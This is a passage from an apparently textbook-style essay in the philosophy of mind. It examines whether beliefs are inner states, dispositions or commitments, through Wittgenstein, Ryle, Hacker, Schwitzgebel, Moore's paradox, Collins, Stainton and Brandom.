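In this example the criterion is inside the patient and the symptom is in plain view. Marta could say the same of belief, with a stored record in place of the bacillus. Wittgenstein's followers think that with the mind, the criterion is in plain view and the symptom is inside. Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, calls a phenomenon a criterion of something if it is part of the meaning of the word that the phenomenon is good, though not infallible, evidence for it. Moaning and clutching one's arm are criteria of pain. For belief, Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, lists asserting that p, agreeing when others assert it, disagreeing when they deny it, and giving p as one's reason for doing something. If scientists discovered that a certain pattern of brain activity usually goes with being convinced, that pattern would be a symptom.

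Since criteria are fallible, Ana could be pretending. Perhaps she has a car round the corner and only wants to get away from a dull dinner. But we know what would expose her, for example if she slowed to a stroll once she was out of sight. Schroeder makes this point about pain. Deceit has its own criteria, and it requires a motive and some intelligence, so it makes no sense to suspect a baby of it. We can imagine that a single groan is a pretence, but not that months of suffering from an obvious and severe injury are. The mere possibility that a statement is false is no reason to doubt it, because every statement about the world could be false.

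### The beetle in the box

Wittgenstein's best-known argument for treating conduct as more than a symptom is in the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. He imagined a community in which everyone has a box containing what they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and they all say they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. They might have different things in their boxes, the thing in a box might keep changing, and a box might even be empty. If they can still use the word "beetle" with one another, it can't be the name of what is in the box, since the contents make no difference to anything they say.

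Wittgenstein was writing about sensations, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose "pain" is the name of something that only the person who has it could ever observe.
2. Then the things that different people call "pain" could be completely different without anyone finding out.
3. A difference that nobody could ever find out can't affect how people use the word with one another, for instance when they talk to a doctor.
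4. So the private thing contributes nothing to what the word means in the language they share.

Wittgenstein accepted that people have pains. He thought that if we treat "pain" as a label for a private object, the object becomes irrelevant to the word's meaning, so we should stop treating the word that way.

The argument counts against the view that "belief" is a name each of us gives to something we find by looking inward. It is a much weaker objection to Fodor's theory. The dinner guests can't see inner sentences, but a scientist with the right instruments might detect them, as with a bacillus. Premise 1 is therefore false of inner sentences, and they would not drop out of consideration as the beetle does. So the argument leaves open whether Ana has an inner representation and whether it made her hurry.

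Schroeder finds another, broader argument in Wittgenstein. Feeling pain can't by itself teach me what it is for somebody else to be in pain, because the only pain I feel is my own. To ascribe pain to another person, I need a criterion for who has it. The same seems true of belief, and here Marta should agree. Before scientists can look for what believers have in their heads, they have to know who the believers are and what they believe, and for that they must rely on what people say and do. Conduct therefore plays a part in how we learn and apply the word "belief", though this doesn't yet show that conduct makes the ascription true.

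### Thin ice

Gilbert Ryle went further in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he listed what it is to believe that the ice is dangerously thin. A skater who believes it tells himself and others so without hesitating, agrees with people who say the same, objects when others deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

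Ryle classed "believe" as a tendency verb. He observed that many of the adjectives we apply to habits and loyalties also apply to beliefs. Beliefs can be obstinate or wavering, and people can slip into them and give them up. But he thought that believers tend to do many different things, not just one. Belief is like hardness in this respect. A hard object resists pressure, scratches softer things and makes a noise when struck, whereas solubility shows itself only in dissolving. Philosophers call properties like belief and hardness multi-track dispositions.

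Ryle's list includes telling oneself that the ice is thin and dwelling on possible disasters, which other people need not notice. The list therefore doesn't quite fit the common reading of Ryle as a behaviourist who wanted to replace talk about the mind with talk about outward behaviour.

### Neither a feeling, a state nor a disposition

Hacker agrees that what people say and do are the criteria for what they believe, but he denies that believing is a disposition, a feeling or a mental state.

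David Hume held that a feeling distinguishes believing an idea from merely having it in mind. He struggled to describe this feeling, trying "force", "vivacity", "solidity" and "firmness". Hacker objects that a person can believe something for years without thinking about it. He also argues that nobody trying to find out whether Ana believes the train leaves at 11.40 would ask what she feels when she thinks of it.

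Hacker uses "mental state" for states of consciousness such as cheerfulness, anxiety and concentration. Sleep ends these states and a telephone call can interrupt them, but a call can't interrupt Ana's belief about the train. Being anxious for a long time is exhausting, whereas nobody gets tired from believing that Paris is in France. Ana may have to think about herself to say whether she is anxious, but to say whether she believes that the last train goes at 11.40, she thinks about the timetable. People can also be in only a few states of mind at once, while they have countless beliefs, and it isn't clear how to count them. For example, believing that a book's cover is red and believing that it isn't green could count as one belief, two or dozens.

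These arguments show that beliefs are unlike moods, but most philosophers who call belief a state aren't comparing it to a mood. They mean any lasting condition, such as the state of a computer's memory, which also persists overnight. Only the point about counting is a problem for them, because if there is no right way to count someone's beliefs, the beliefs can't be matched one by one to items in the brain.

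Hacker's case against dispositions begins in a similar way. He says human dispositions are general traits, such as tactlessness or a cheerful temperament, so Ana can be inclined to catch tonight's train but can't have a disposition to catch it. A dispositionalist can reply that they never meant this kind of disposition, so Hacker turns to the looser claim that to believe p is to tend to act as if p were true. He gives several counterexamples. Foxes act as if protein were nutritious, but it would be absurd to say they believe it. In Stalin's Russia, sensible people acted as if Stalin were benevolent without believing that he was. And someone might read that Kublai Khan was married to a Nestorian Christian, believe it for a few minutes and forget it, without it ever affecting anything they did. Hacker also suspects that "acting as if p" only means "acting as if one believed p", which would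 make the definition circular. Besides, "I believe it's raining, but it isn't" is a sort of contradiction (Moore's paradox), whereas "I tend to act as if it were raining, but it isn't" only calls for an explanation.

I think Hacker's most important objection is that belief explains the tendency. Ana is liable to run when she sees a clock showing 11.30 *because* she believes the train leaves at 11.40, so the belief can't just be that liability. Citing the belief also gives her reason for running, which "She is the sort of person who runs for trains" does not.

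A dispositionalist can reply that Ana's belief includes far more than running, in particular treating the departure time as a reason when she makes plans. When we say that she ran because of her belief, we place the running in that wider pattern, and since treating the time as a reason is part of the pattern, the explanation can also give her reason. This probably does not capture everything we mean by "because", since Alice had two reasons for going to her office and acted on only one of them. But it shows that the explanation need not be empty.

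Hacker doesn't replace the three categories he rejects with another. He thinks there may be no illuminating answer to what kind of thing a belief is, and that we do better to trace how the concept connects with doubt, surprise, certainty and reasons. He points out that the criteria for being in pain also consist in what people say and do, and nobody concludes from this that pain is a disposition.

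### Three ways to connect belief with conduct

Hacker's position, behaviourism and the account Eric Schwitzgebel has built on Ryle's list are easy to confuse. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to distinguish them. A man in Moscow in 1937 believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but is careful never to show it.

On a behaviourist definition, to believe p is to be disposed to behave in certain ways that we can describe without psychological words. On this view there must be something the Muscovite would do, perhaps speak out if the political climate changed, and his belief is his disposition to do it.

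Someone who relies on defeasible criteria, meaning evidence that further facts can cancel, needn't say what a person's belief consists in. If a man praises Stalin, that would normally count as evidence that he approves of him, but his fear of the police cancels it. We may never be able to tell whether he approves, but we understand what it would be for him to approve, because we can tell what people think in countless other cases. Schroeder says the same of the conjecture that Queen Victoria remembered her wedding day just before she died. Nobody can check it, but it is presumably true or false, because people can often check whether someone remembers something.

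In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) says what belief consists in, and doesn't restrict it to behaviour. His view relies on stereotypes, the clusters of properties that people associate with a kind of thing. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a white tiger or a three-legged one is still a tiger. The stereotype for being hot-tempered is made up of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool off. Schwitzgebel holds that every belief also has a stereotype made up of dispositions, and that to believe p is to match the stereotype for believing p closely enough and in the right respects.

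The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes outward behaviour, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. It also includes experiences, such as saying silently to oneself that there is beer and feeling surprised to find none, and what Schwitzgebel calls cognitive dispositions, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The Muscovite matches the stereotype for thinking the purges wrong partly because of what he says under his breath and the disgust he feels, and he has a good excuse for not showing it.

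How close a match has to be depends on why we are asking. A child has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we may well say that she believes they landed in 1620. In other conversations we might hesitate to say so. Schwitzgebel thinks nothing about the child changes between these conversations, and that once we know all her dispositions there are no further facts about what she believes.

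The three positions answer different questions. The appeal to criteria concerns what "believes" means and what counts as evidence that someone believes something, while Schwitzgebel's account concerns what makes the ascription true. The behaviourist definition, the most vulnerable of the three, was meant to answer all of these questions.

### Desires, Spartans and a doubt about criteria

Chisholm raised the main objection to a behaviourist definition of belief, using the example of Jones and his aunt. The definition has to mention what else the person wants and believes, because otherwise it is false of anyone with unusual wants, but a definition that mentions these is no longer behaviourist.

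I think this refutes the behaviourist definition, at least for beliefs taken one at a time. It doesn't refute the view that conduct is a criterion, because a criterion only has to count in favour of the ascription, and conduct can do that given ordinary wants. Schwitzgebel accepts Chisholm's point. His stereotypes mention other beliefs and desires, and he says this would be circular only if he were trying to do without talk of belief. That seems fair, but it means the account wouldn't explain belief to someone who had no idea what a belief was, though it can help us decide whether a particular person has a particular belief.

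His account also has to excuse some deviations from the stereotype. If Joe is stingy with his beer, he may deny having any, and we don't conclude that he has forgotten it. With enough excuses, however, anyone could match any stereotype. Schwitzgebel admits that he has no rule for telling good excuses from bad ones. Instead, he asks how widespread the person's deviations are and how much they matter. Joe denies having beer only when a thirsty visitor might drink it, and he still goes to the fridge when he is alone. We can therefore still say that he believes he has beer, just as we can say that traffic in Los Angeles slows down at five o'clock on weekdays despite a quiet public holiday.

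Hilary Putnam raised another problem in 1963 by imagining a society of "super-Spartans" who feel pain but never show the usual signs of it, except perhaps by avoiding what hurts them. If such people are possible, being in pain can't consist in being disposed to groan.

The case only partly applies to belief. We can imagine pain without groaning because the feel of pain might remain, but if Hacker is right, belief has no feel of its own. It is also much harder to stop showing one's beliefs than to stop groaning. A super-Spartan who walks round a hole in the road shows that he thinks it is there, and even his silence about his pain suggests that he thinks complaining is shameful. People can keep a single belief secret for life, but someone who kept all their beliefs out of their conduct could hardly act at all.

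Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" are closer to the kind of case the objection requires. They have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally incapable of acting on them. Schwitzgebel replies that they would still draw conclusions and have the experiences that go with belief, and that if they didn't, we would have no reason to call them believers. This reply rescues his account, but a behaviourist can't use it. A defender of criteria can say that we understand the story only because we already know how people like us show their beliefs about the weather.

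In *The Role of Criteria in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*, Koethe (1977) thinks it unlikely that any mental state has criteria in the sense most interpreters had in mind at the time. On their reading, if some behaviour is a criterion of a mental state, then "Someone who behaves like this is in that state", or at least "very probably is", must be a necessary truth, or true by definition or a rule of language. One reason to agree with Koethe is that groaning would be poor evidence of pain in a country where most people who groaned were pretending, so even the version with "very probably" isn't necessarily true.

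A defender can retreat to the claim that groaning has to be good evidence in the ordinary cases from which people learn the word. Koethe himself suggests that criteria fix the reference of mental words, rather as colour and weight let people pick out gold before they knew any chemistry. If he is right about belief, someone can accept everything said so far about criteria and still hold, with Marta, that "belief" names whatever inner state lies behind the conduct. But the suggestion works only if one kind of state lies behind the conduct. If brains store information as Ramsey and colleagues' small networks did, criteria could pick out the believers without picking out any separate state that was the belief.

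Schwitzgebel calls his account "superficial" because it identifies having a belief with a surface pattern rather than with what causes the pattern. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. They note that his main argument for it is that it deals better than deeper accounts do with people who seem to be in between believing something and not believing it.

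### Juliet

The best known of these people is Juliet, whom Schwitzgebel describes at length in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. She is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and often, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. When one of them says something clever, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had, and this affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

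Juliet's sincere assertions that the races are intellectually equal are criteria for saying that she believes it, but much of her conduct counts against it. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. If we want to know which side she will take in a debate, it is enough to say that she believes it, but a black student wondering whether to take her class can reasonably be told that she doesn't. A careful answer has to say in which respects she is like someone who believes it and in which she isn't. This doesn't mean that she is 60 per cent confident, since she has no doubts at all in a debate.

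Other philosophers have wanted a definite verdict. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes what she says, because belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence. They would not count her other reactions, which Gendler calls "alief", as belief. Schwitzgebel answers that habits respond to evidence too. Someone who learns that "LOL" stands for "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love" may start to react differently to it. And Juliet's avowals are so bound up with her politics that contrary evidence might not easily shift them. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, also opposes giving speech and conscious judgement priority over action.

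David Hunter's approach implies that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from that belief. This fits her daily conduct but ignores her considered judgement. Darrell Rowbottom's approach implies that her beliefs change with the situation, but then it is hard to say what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, or if she marks down a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with every word of its conclusion. A view like Brie Gertler's implies that she believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. Schwitzgebel compares this to calling a computer both reliable and unreliable when it crashes only after printing. We would still have to explain when it crashes, and the two labels would add nothing to that explanation.

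Marta would want to look inside Juliet's mind. Perhaps Juliet has two conflicting records in separate fragments of her mind, as David Lewis may have had about Nassau Street, and that might explain her behaviour very well. Schwitzgebel allows that a person could have contradictory representations. But he points out that, even for representationalists, a representation counts as a belief only if the rest of the mind uses it in the right ways, and Juliet's mind would use each record in only some of those ways. I think he is right that finding both records would not settle what she believes about the races in general. We can still ascribe more specific beliefs to her without hesitation, such as the belief that the student in the third row is unlikely to say anything interesting.

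### Reciting a creed

A problem like Juliet's may be inherent in religious life. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, following the anthropologist Rodney Needham, has argued that much religious practice fails the criteria for belief. If he is right, and criteria are part of what "believes" means, then people are wrong to infer from a ritual that its participants believe a doctrine, much as they would be wrong to call a man angry who showed no sign of anger and had no reason to hide it.

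Suppose a man joins in every Sunday when his congregation says that the dead will rise. He never gives this as a reason for doing anything, draws no conclusions from it, and isn't interested when someone offers evidence for or against it. He mourns his wife as his unbelieving neighbour mourns his. The words he recites sound like an assertion, but reciting in unison at a set time is weak evidence of sincere assertion, and he meets none of the other criteria for belief.

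There are several ways to resist this argument. The doctrine, like most people's belief that there is a church in Nice, may have little bearing on everyday life. The man may be grieving over a long separation. And many religious people plainly meet the criteria, since they pray for things and expect to get them, or give up money and comfort and gladly say why. So one has to make the argument separately for each practice and each person, and it can't show that religious people in general lack religious beliefs.

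For the man in the example, though, the argument seems good. We needn't accuse him of hypocrisy, because he may be doing something other than stating a belief. Hacker notes that "I believe" can announce a stand, a use close to trusting someone or believing *in* them. Marta can't easily defend the ascription by supposing that he has the doctrine stored, because on Fodor's theory a stored sentence is a belief only if he is ready to reason and act on it. Schwitzgebel would probably place him between believing and not believing, closer to not believing than Juliet is.

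### Ana and the alien

Ana's case is still straightforward, since she meets the criteria and has no reason to pretend. The ascription is true on every account in this section that gives truth conditions for it, and none requires a separate inner item for the departure time.

Nobody knows what is inside Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer. A behaviourist would say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, and would not inquire further. Someone who relies on criteria would point to his years of talking about football, correcting other people's scores and changing his bets when a rule changes, and would count this evidence as good as the evidence for anyone's beliefs. Rudolfo does much more than Hacker's foxes, which act as if protein were nutritious but never treat that fact as a reason. The evidence is still defeasible. If surgeons found a radio receiver inside him, and a man in another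 building was choosing his every word, we would ascribe the beliefs to that man instead. We would do so because the conduct was not Rudolfo's, and not because Rudolfo lacked a stored sentence about field goals. A machine that looked up all its replies in an enormous table would be harder to judge.

Of the three accounts, only Schwitzgebel's allows that Rudolfo's ordinary conduct, even if it is all his own, might leave out part of what belief involves. The stereotype for a belief includes feeling surprised and saying things silently to oneself, and Rudolfo might do neither. He would then match only the outward part of the stereotype and perhaps the cognitive part, though that would be enough for someone who wanted his help with a tax return.

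## What a speaker commits to by saying "I believe"

"I believe it is raining, and it is not raining" is true of anyone who thinks it is raining when it isn't. A friend can naturally say of such a person, "She believes it's raining, and it isn't," and an hour later she can say the same of herself in the past tense. But it would be absurd for her to say it of herself in the present tense.

In the 1940s, G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences that may well be true but are absurd to assert. He found this paradoxical, and philosophers call the puzzle Moore's paradox. *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion* (Williams, 1996) quotes two of his examples. The speaker of "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not" claims a belief and denies its content. The speaker of "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did" asserts something and denies believing it.

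The puzzle is awkward for anyone who thinks, like Marta, that "I believe it is raining" reports a state inside the speaker. On that view, Moore's sentence is about two separate things, the speaker's mind and the weather, and statements about separate things don't usually clash. Someone can sensibly say, "I wrote 'rain' in my diary for today, and it is not raining." Anyone who thinks a belief is like an entry in an inner diary has to explain why the believer can't report the entry and add that it is wrong.

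### Collins's argument

Arthur Collins thought that she would be able to, and that this refutes the idea of an inner entry. He first argued against that idea in *Could our beliefs be representations in our brains?* (1979), and later extended the argument to dispositions, states of an immaterial soul and anything else a belief might consist in. In *The Deflation of Belief States*, Stainton (1997) places him in a tradition that compares believing to winning a game or being eligible to vote. A woman is eligible to vote because of her age and citizenship, and nobody would look for her eligibility inside her.

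Collins sets three requirements for an account of what "I believe that p" means:

1. The speaker runs the risk of being wrong about p. If it is dry outside, someone who says "I believe it is raining" is wrong about the weather, however well she knows her own mind.
2. The sentence can be true when p is false, because people believe falsehoods.
3. "Believe" means the same in "I believe that p" and "She believes that p", although only "I believe that p" commits the speaker to p.

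*Moore's paradox and epistemic risk* (1996) defends the view that "I believe that p" amounts to "p, or I am mistaken about p". On this view, "I believe that" makes an assertion more guarded without changing its subject, much as "unless I'm much mistaken" does. Similarly, "John believes that it snows in Montevideo" amounts to "It snows in Montevideo, or John is mistaken about that". A speaker who says this doesn't claim that it snows there, since John may be mistaken.

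As it stands, the analysis makes belief far too easy. A statement of the form "p or q" is true whenever p is true. Moran (1994), in *Arthur Collins's The Nature of Mental Things*, takes as his example Ed Koch, a former mayor of New York. If it is raining, then "It is raining, or Ed Koch is much mistaken" is true even if Koch is asleep in a room without windows. By this reasoning everybody believes every truth. Collins has a fuller version that avoids the problem:

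*Either p, and I am right about p; or not p, and I am mistaken about p.*

Koch, who has no opinion about the rain, is neither right nor mistaken about it, so he no longer counts as believing in it.

Stainton shows how the original version of the analysis would explain the absurdity of Moore's sentence, and the explanation carries over to the fuller one:

1. The speaker says, "I believe it is raining, and it is not raining."
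2. According to the analysis, this amounts to "Either it is raining and I am right about that, or it is not raining and I am mistaken about that; and it is not raining."
3. The final clause rules out the possibility that it is raining and she is right. So she is saying that it is not raining and that she is mistaken about it.
4. To be mistaken about it when it is not raining, she must take it to be raining.
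5. But to call this a mistake, she must take it not to be raining.
6. So she takes it both to be raining and not to be raining.

This explains why the sentence is absurd to say, but it doesn't make the sentence a contradiction like "It is raining and it is not raining", which can never be true. Collins himself requires that people can believe falsehoods, so Moore's sentence can be true. The conflict arises only at step 5, from what a speaker must think to call something a mistake, and people who regard beliefs as inner states can use that step too.

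Collins's conclusion about states needs a further premise, that nobody risks being wrong about the weather just by saying that she is in a certain state. Suppose that believing it is raining consisted in having some pattern of brain activity. "I have that pattern" could be true or false whatever the weather, and a speaker who said it would take no stand on the rain. Since someone who says "I believe it is raining" does take a stand, Collins concludes that no such pattern makes the statement true.

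As Moran notes, the argument applies to any account on which believing p consists in something we can identify without settling whether p. It is therefore as much a problem for Schwitzgebel's account as for Fodor's, because "I match the stereotype for believing that it is raining" also leaves open whether it is raining.

### Does the analysis fit the word?

Stainton accepts the three requirements but rejects the analysis. He argues that a correct analysis would have the same logical behaviour as the sentence it analyses, and that this one doesn't.

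"John believes that a liberal will win" has two readings. It can mean that John expects the winner, whoever it is, to be a liberal, or that there is a particular liberal whom John expects to win. Collins's analysis would give the sentence only one reading, that either a liberal will win and John is right about that, or no liberal will win and he is mistaken.

The same difficulty arises with Lois Lane. Superman can fly, and Lois is right about his flying. If "is right about" works like "weighs more than", so that we can use either name for the man, then she is also right about Clark Kent's flying. The analysis then wrongly implies that she believes Clark Kent can fly. Collins could say that "is right about" works more like "believes", so that the choice of name matters. But then we would have to know what Lois believes before we could say what she is right about, and the analysis would explain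 belief in terms of belief.

Another of Stainton's examples, from the reign of Elizabeth II, leads to the same circularity. Jason wrongly thinks that Canada has no queen, so he holds that the sentence "The present Queen of Canada lives in Ottawa" is neither true nor false. In fact the sentence is false, because she lives in England, and Jason is mistaken about it. On the fuller analysis, these two facts imply that he believes she lives in Ottawa, but he doesn't. The natural reply is that Jason's mistake is the wrong sort, because he never *believed* the false statement. This is surely correct, but it uses the idea of belief that Collins was trying to analyse.

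Another of Stainton's objections seems weaker. "John believes that it snows in Montevideo" entails that John believes something, and Stainton doubts that Collins's paraphrases can preserve this inference. But Collins could perhaps paraphrase the conclusion as "There is something that John is either right or mistaken about", which does seem to follow.

Even a correct analysis of what "believes" means might not explain what beliefs are. Stainton thinks these are different questions, as the meaning of "gold" and the nature of gold seem to be.

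### The argument from use

Collins may be able to do without the analysis. Stainton finds a second argument in his work, which relies only on how people use the words:

1. Saying "I believe that p" commits the speaker to p.
2. If belief were an inner state, saying "I believe that p" would commit the speaker only to a claim about herself.
3. So belief is not an inner state.

Someone who says "I believe that Kurt Cobain is alive" is wrong about the singer, who died in 1994. Collins argues that if she were only reporting a state of her brain, she would have said nothing about him and could be right even though he is dead.

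Stainton accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because speakers routinely communicate more than they strictly say. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about someone's abilities, but speakers use it to make a request. "I fear that the train has gone" describes the speaker's fear, but a listener on the platform will take her to be telling him that the train has gone, and if it is still there, she was wrong about the train. "I suspect", "I sense" and "I presume" usually commit the speaker in the same way. Listeners are rarely interested in a stranger's state of mind for its own sake, so they look for a further point in the remark. Philosophers call a thought that a speaker conveys in this way, without stating it, an implicature.

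"I believe that p" could therefore describe an inner state and still commit the speaker to p by implicature. This explanation meets all three of Collins's requirements. The speaker risks being wrong about p because she has conveyed it. Her statement can be true when p is false because, strictly, it is about her. And "believe" has one meaning, since "She believes that p" describes the same sort of state in someone else.

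Collins objects that speakers can always cancel an implicature. Someone can say "I fear the train has gone, though it probably hasn't", but "I believe the train has gone, though it hasn't" is Moore's absurdity again. Stainton replies with an example from Dan Sperber. A patient tells his doctor that he must be going mad, because he deeply believes that rain is always an illusion, although he can see that it is raining. So, he says, he believes that it isn't raining, and yet it is. The remark makes sense as a report about the patient's mind, which is what the doctor wants to know about. It is less clear that the patient believes what he says he believes. If he has brought an umbrella, he may be more like Juliet, the professor whose reactions don't fit her considered opinions.

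Stainton also imagines a language with a verb "credo", stipulating that "I credo that p" ascribes a substantial inner state to the speaker and nothing else. Its speakers might still say "I credo that it's raining" mainly to tell one another about the rain. If so, "believe" may also stand for an inner state, even though English speakers use "I believe" to talk about the world.

### What an assertion expresses

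Philosophers who take beliefs to be inner states have their own explanation of Moore's paradox. Someone who asserts that it is not raining expresses the belief that it is not raining. If she adds "but I believe that it is", she ascribes the opposite belief to herself, and her listeners don't know how to interpret her. Moore similarly said that by asserting something we imply that we don't believe the opposite, because people in general don't assert what they disbelieve. John Searle ties assertion to belief more closely by treating belief as a sincerity condition of assertion, so that even a liar's assertion expresses a belief, though not one he has.

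This explanation also covers the sentence about the pictures, since the speaker first expresses a belief and then denies having it. Collins's analysis turns that sentence into "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, and I am not right about that". This is odd only because the speaker has just taken a stand on where she went, so the absurdity again depends on what people do when they assert something.

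Freitag, in *Wittgenstein on "I believe"*, develops a variant from Wittgenstein's remarks. Someone who says "I promise to come" makes a promise rather than just describing one. Similarly, Freitag thinks, "I believe that it is raining" normally expresses a belief about the weather, and it also conveys, by implicature, a hesitant assertion that it is raining. Moore's speaker, who says "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't", therefore expresses two contradictory beliefs, just as someone who says "Close the window, though I want you to leave it open" expresses conflicting desires.

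But "I believe" doesn't always work like this. Someone who says "If I believe that it will be raining, I'll take an umbrella" is supposing something about herself, not expressing a belief about rain. Freitag concludes that people can also use "I believe that p" as an ordinary report, for example on a psychologist's couch. The umbrella example is a problem for philosophers who think that "I believe that" only softens a claim, because on their view the supposition would be about the weather.

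Moore's sentence would be just as absurd if someone only thought it, with no listener to confuse, so implicature can't be the whole explanation. According to *What Moore's paradox is about*, the prevailing view is that we should first explain why it is odd to believe such a thing, and that this will also explain why it is odd to say it. The idea behind the rival explanation still applies to silent thought. A person who sincerely judges that it isn't raining normally believes, at least for the moment, that it isn't. If she also thinks that she believes it is raining, then either she is wrong about herself or she has contradictory beliefs. This is true whether beliefs are stored records, as Marta thinks, or patterns of readiness, as Paul thinks.

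### Why we take people's word for what they believe

"I believe" also differs from "she believes" in that we need evidence to say what somebody else believes, but seldom ask people for evidence of what they believe themselves. Philosophers call such first-person statements avowals. Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes avowals of sensations, such as "I have a headache", from avowals of attitudes, such as "I believe that term ends on the 27th". A person who sincerely says that she has a headache, and understands the words, has one. She can deceive herself about her beliefs, so her word has less authority there, but it would still be odd to ask how she can tell, or for her to say that she has no idea.

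A speaker can't altogether lose this authority about her own attitudes. If a man turns out to be colour-blind, his friends can stop trusting him about colours. But they can't treat him as generally unreliable about what he believes, hopes and intends while still regarding him as sincere and as understanding what he says. If they did, in Wright's view, they would no longer be thinking of him as someone who has attitudes at all.

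Wright thinks we can't explain this authority about our attitudes by supposing that each of us has a private view of our own inner states, like someone looking into a kaleidoscope that nobody else can look into. One reason is that whether someone expected something depends on what she goes on to say and do, which she can't see by looking inward at the time.

He also rejects the proposal that avowals only express mental states, as a groan expresses pain, and so are not claims to knowledge. He describes a secret agent who shows no sign of pain under torture while his torturers detect it with instruments. If the agent could know about his pain only from the kind of evidence they have, he would know less about it than they do, which is absurd. A person who thinks "My headache has gone" without saying it also has the same authority as one who says it aloud.

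Wright reads Wittgenstein as holding that this authority needs no deeper explanation. On this reading, part of ascribing attitudes to people is accepting what they say about their own attitudes, unless we can make better sense of them by overruling it. Wright worries that this may amount to refusing to answer the question.

Hamilton (2000), in *The authority of avowals and the concept of belief*, defends what he calls the "decision principle": once I have decided whether p, there is no further question for me whether I believe that p. This fits Ana, who thinks about the timetable when her friend asks what she believes. Hamilton holds that avowals are expressive but can still be assertions. He also holds that philosophers who take belief to consist in a disposition fail to respect the principle. They can reply that deciding whether p normally gives a person the dispositions that go with the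 resulting belief. Sometimes it doesn't, as with Juliet, who decided long ago that the races are equally intelligent but can still wonder whether she fully believes it.

Smithies, in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, objects to the view, often credited to Ryle, that we learn what we believe by observing our own behaviour, on the grounds that we can know we have a belief even when it makes no relevant difference to what we do. Someone could accept this objection and still hold that beliefs are dispositions or inner states, because it concerns only how we know our beliefs. Gregory (2024), in *Speaking Sense*, discusses Nico Silins's alternative, that consciously judging that p justifies a person in ascribing to herself the belief that p. On his view, she doesn't need to look inward at a stored state or consult a record of her own behaviour.

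### Reading one's own mind from outside

Collins's argument depends on the claim that, if beliefs were inner states, people could report them and stay neutral about whether they were true. Brandom (1994), in *Expressing and Attributing Beliefs*, describes an objection from David Finkelstein. Suppose that to believe something is to have a sentence in one's "belief box", and that an instrument called a cerebroscope can read these sentences. Finkelstein considers whether someone could look at the screen and say, "I believe that Kant lived in Königsberg, but I take no stand on where he lived." He answers that, if the theory is correct, having the sentence in her belief box makes the speaker do what believers do, including answer "Königsberg" when asked. If she really has no view, either the instrument is faulty or the theory is wrong. Moran makes the same point about brain states in general.

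People sometimes infer what they believe from their own behaviour. Garfield, in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, gives the example of someone who realises that he must believe his father wants to kill him, because nothing else explains his own behaviour. He could intelligibly add that his father wants no such thing. Moran thinks that such a person has a conflict to resolve, but that the conflict can arise on any account of belief. It could arise even if we said only that to believe something is to take it to be true. It requires only that a person's beliefs be facts about her for which there can be evidence.

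Brandom thinks Finkelstein's objection misses Collins's point, which he takes to be mainly about what we are doing when we say what we believe. He allows that people can ascribe beliefs to themselves without taking a stand. In one of his examples, someone finds a scrap of paper in a library that reads "Kant lived in Königsberg", and says that whoever wrote it believes that Kant lived in Königsberg, not realising that she wrote it herself. She has ascribed a belief to herself without making the commitment about Kant that she would have made by saying "I believe that Kant lived in Königsberg".

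If she does have the belief, the same fact about her makes both statements true. What she commits to depends on how she describes that fact, and in particular on whether she recognises that she is the believer. Similarly, "I have this pattern in my brain" may commit her to nothing about Kant because she doesn't know that having the pattern is believing that he lived in Königsberg. So Collins can't infer that the pattern isn't her belief from her lack of commitment when she reports it.

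His observation about speech still holds. If Ana tells her friend "I believe the last train leaves at 11.40", and he arrives at 11.35 to find that it left at 11.20, she can't excuse herself by saying that she was only describing her own mind. Any account of belief has to allow for this, and an account on which Ana could sincerely believe the train left at 11.40 while having no view about when it left would be a poor one. But a stored record that made her ready to stand by the time and plan her evening around it would meet that condition, and so would Paul's pattern of readiness without a separate record.

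## Beliefs as commitments tracked by a community

Ana has told her friend that the last train leaves at 11.40, so he can plan his evening around it, ask her how she knows, and complain if he ends up stranded. Robert Brandom thinks that when we ascribe beliefs, we keep track of rights and duties like these. On his account, to say that Ana believes the train leaves at 11.40 is to hold her to a commitment, rather as we might hold her to a promise. A promise binds her even if she forgets it, and it is not something inside her.

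Brandom explains believing that something is so in terms of knowing how to do things, such as using sentences and reasoning with them. He therefore starts with what people do when they assert something.

### Keeping score

When Ana asserts that the train leaves at 11.40, she commits herself to the claim and takes on a duty to give reasons for it if challenged. She also entitles her listeners to repeat it and act on it, and a listener who is asked how he knows can refer the questioner to Ana. Lance (1998), in *Some Reflections on the Sport of Language*, sums up the view by describing assertion as "an undertaking of justificatory responsibility".

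Someone can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. If Ana had guessed the time and stated it as a fact, she would have been just as committed, but she would have had no good answer to a challenge. Brandom thinks speakers normally count as entitled until someone has a reason to object. Otherwise every reason would need a further reason, and nobody could finish defending a claim.

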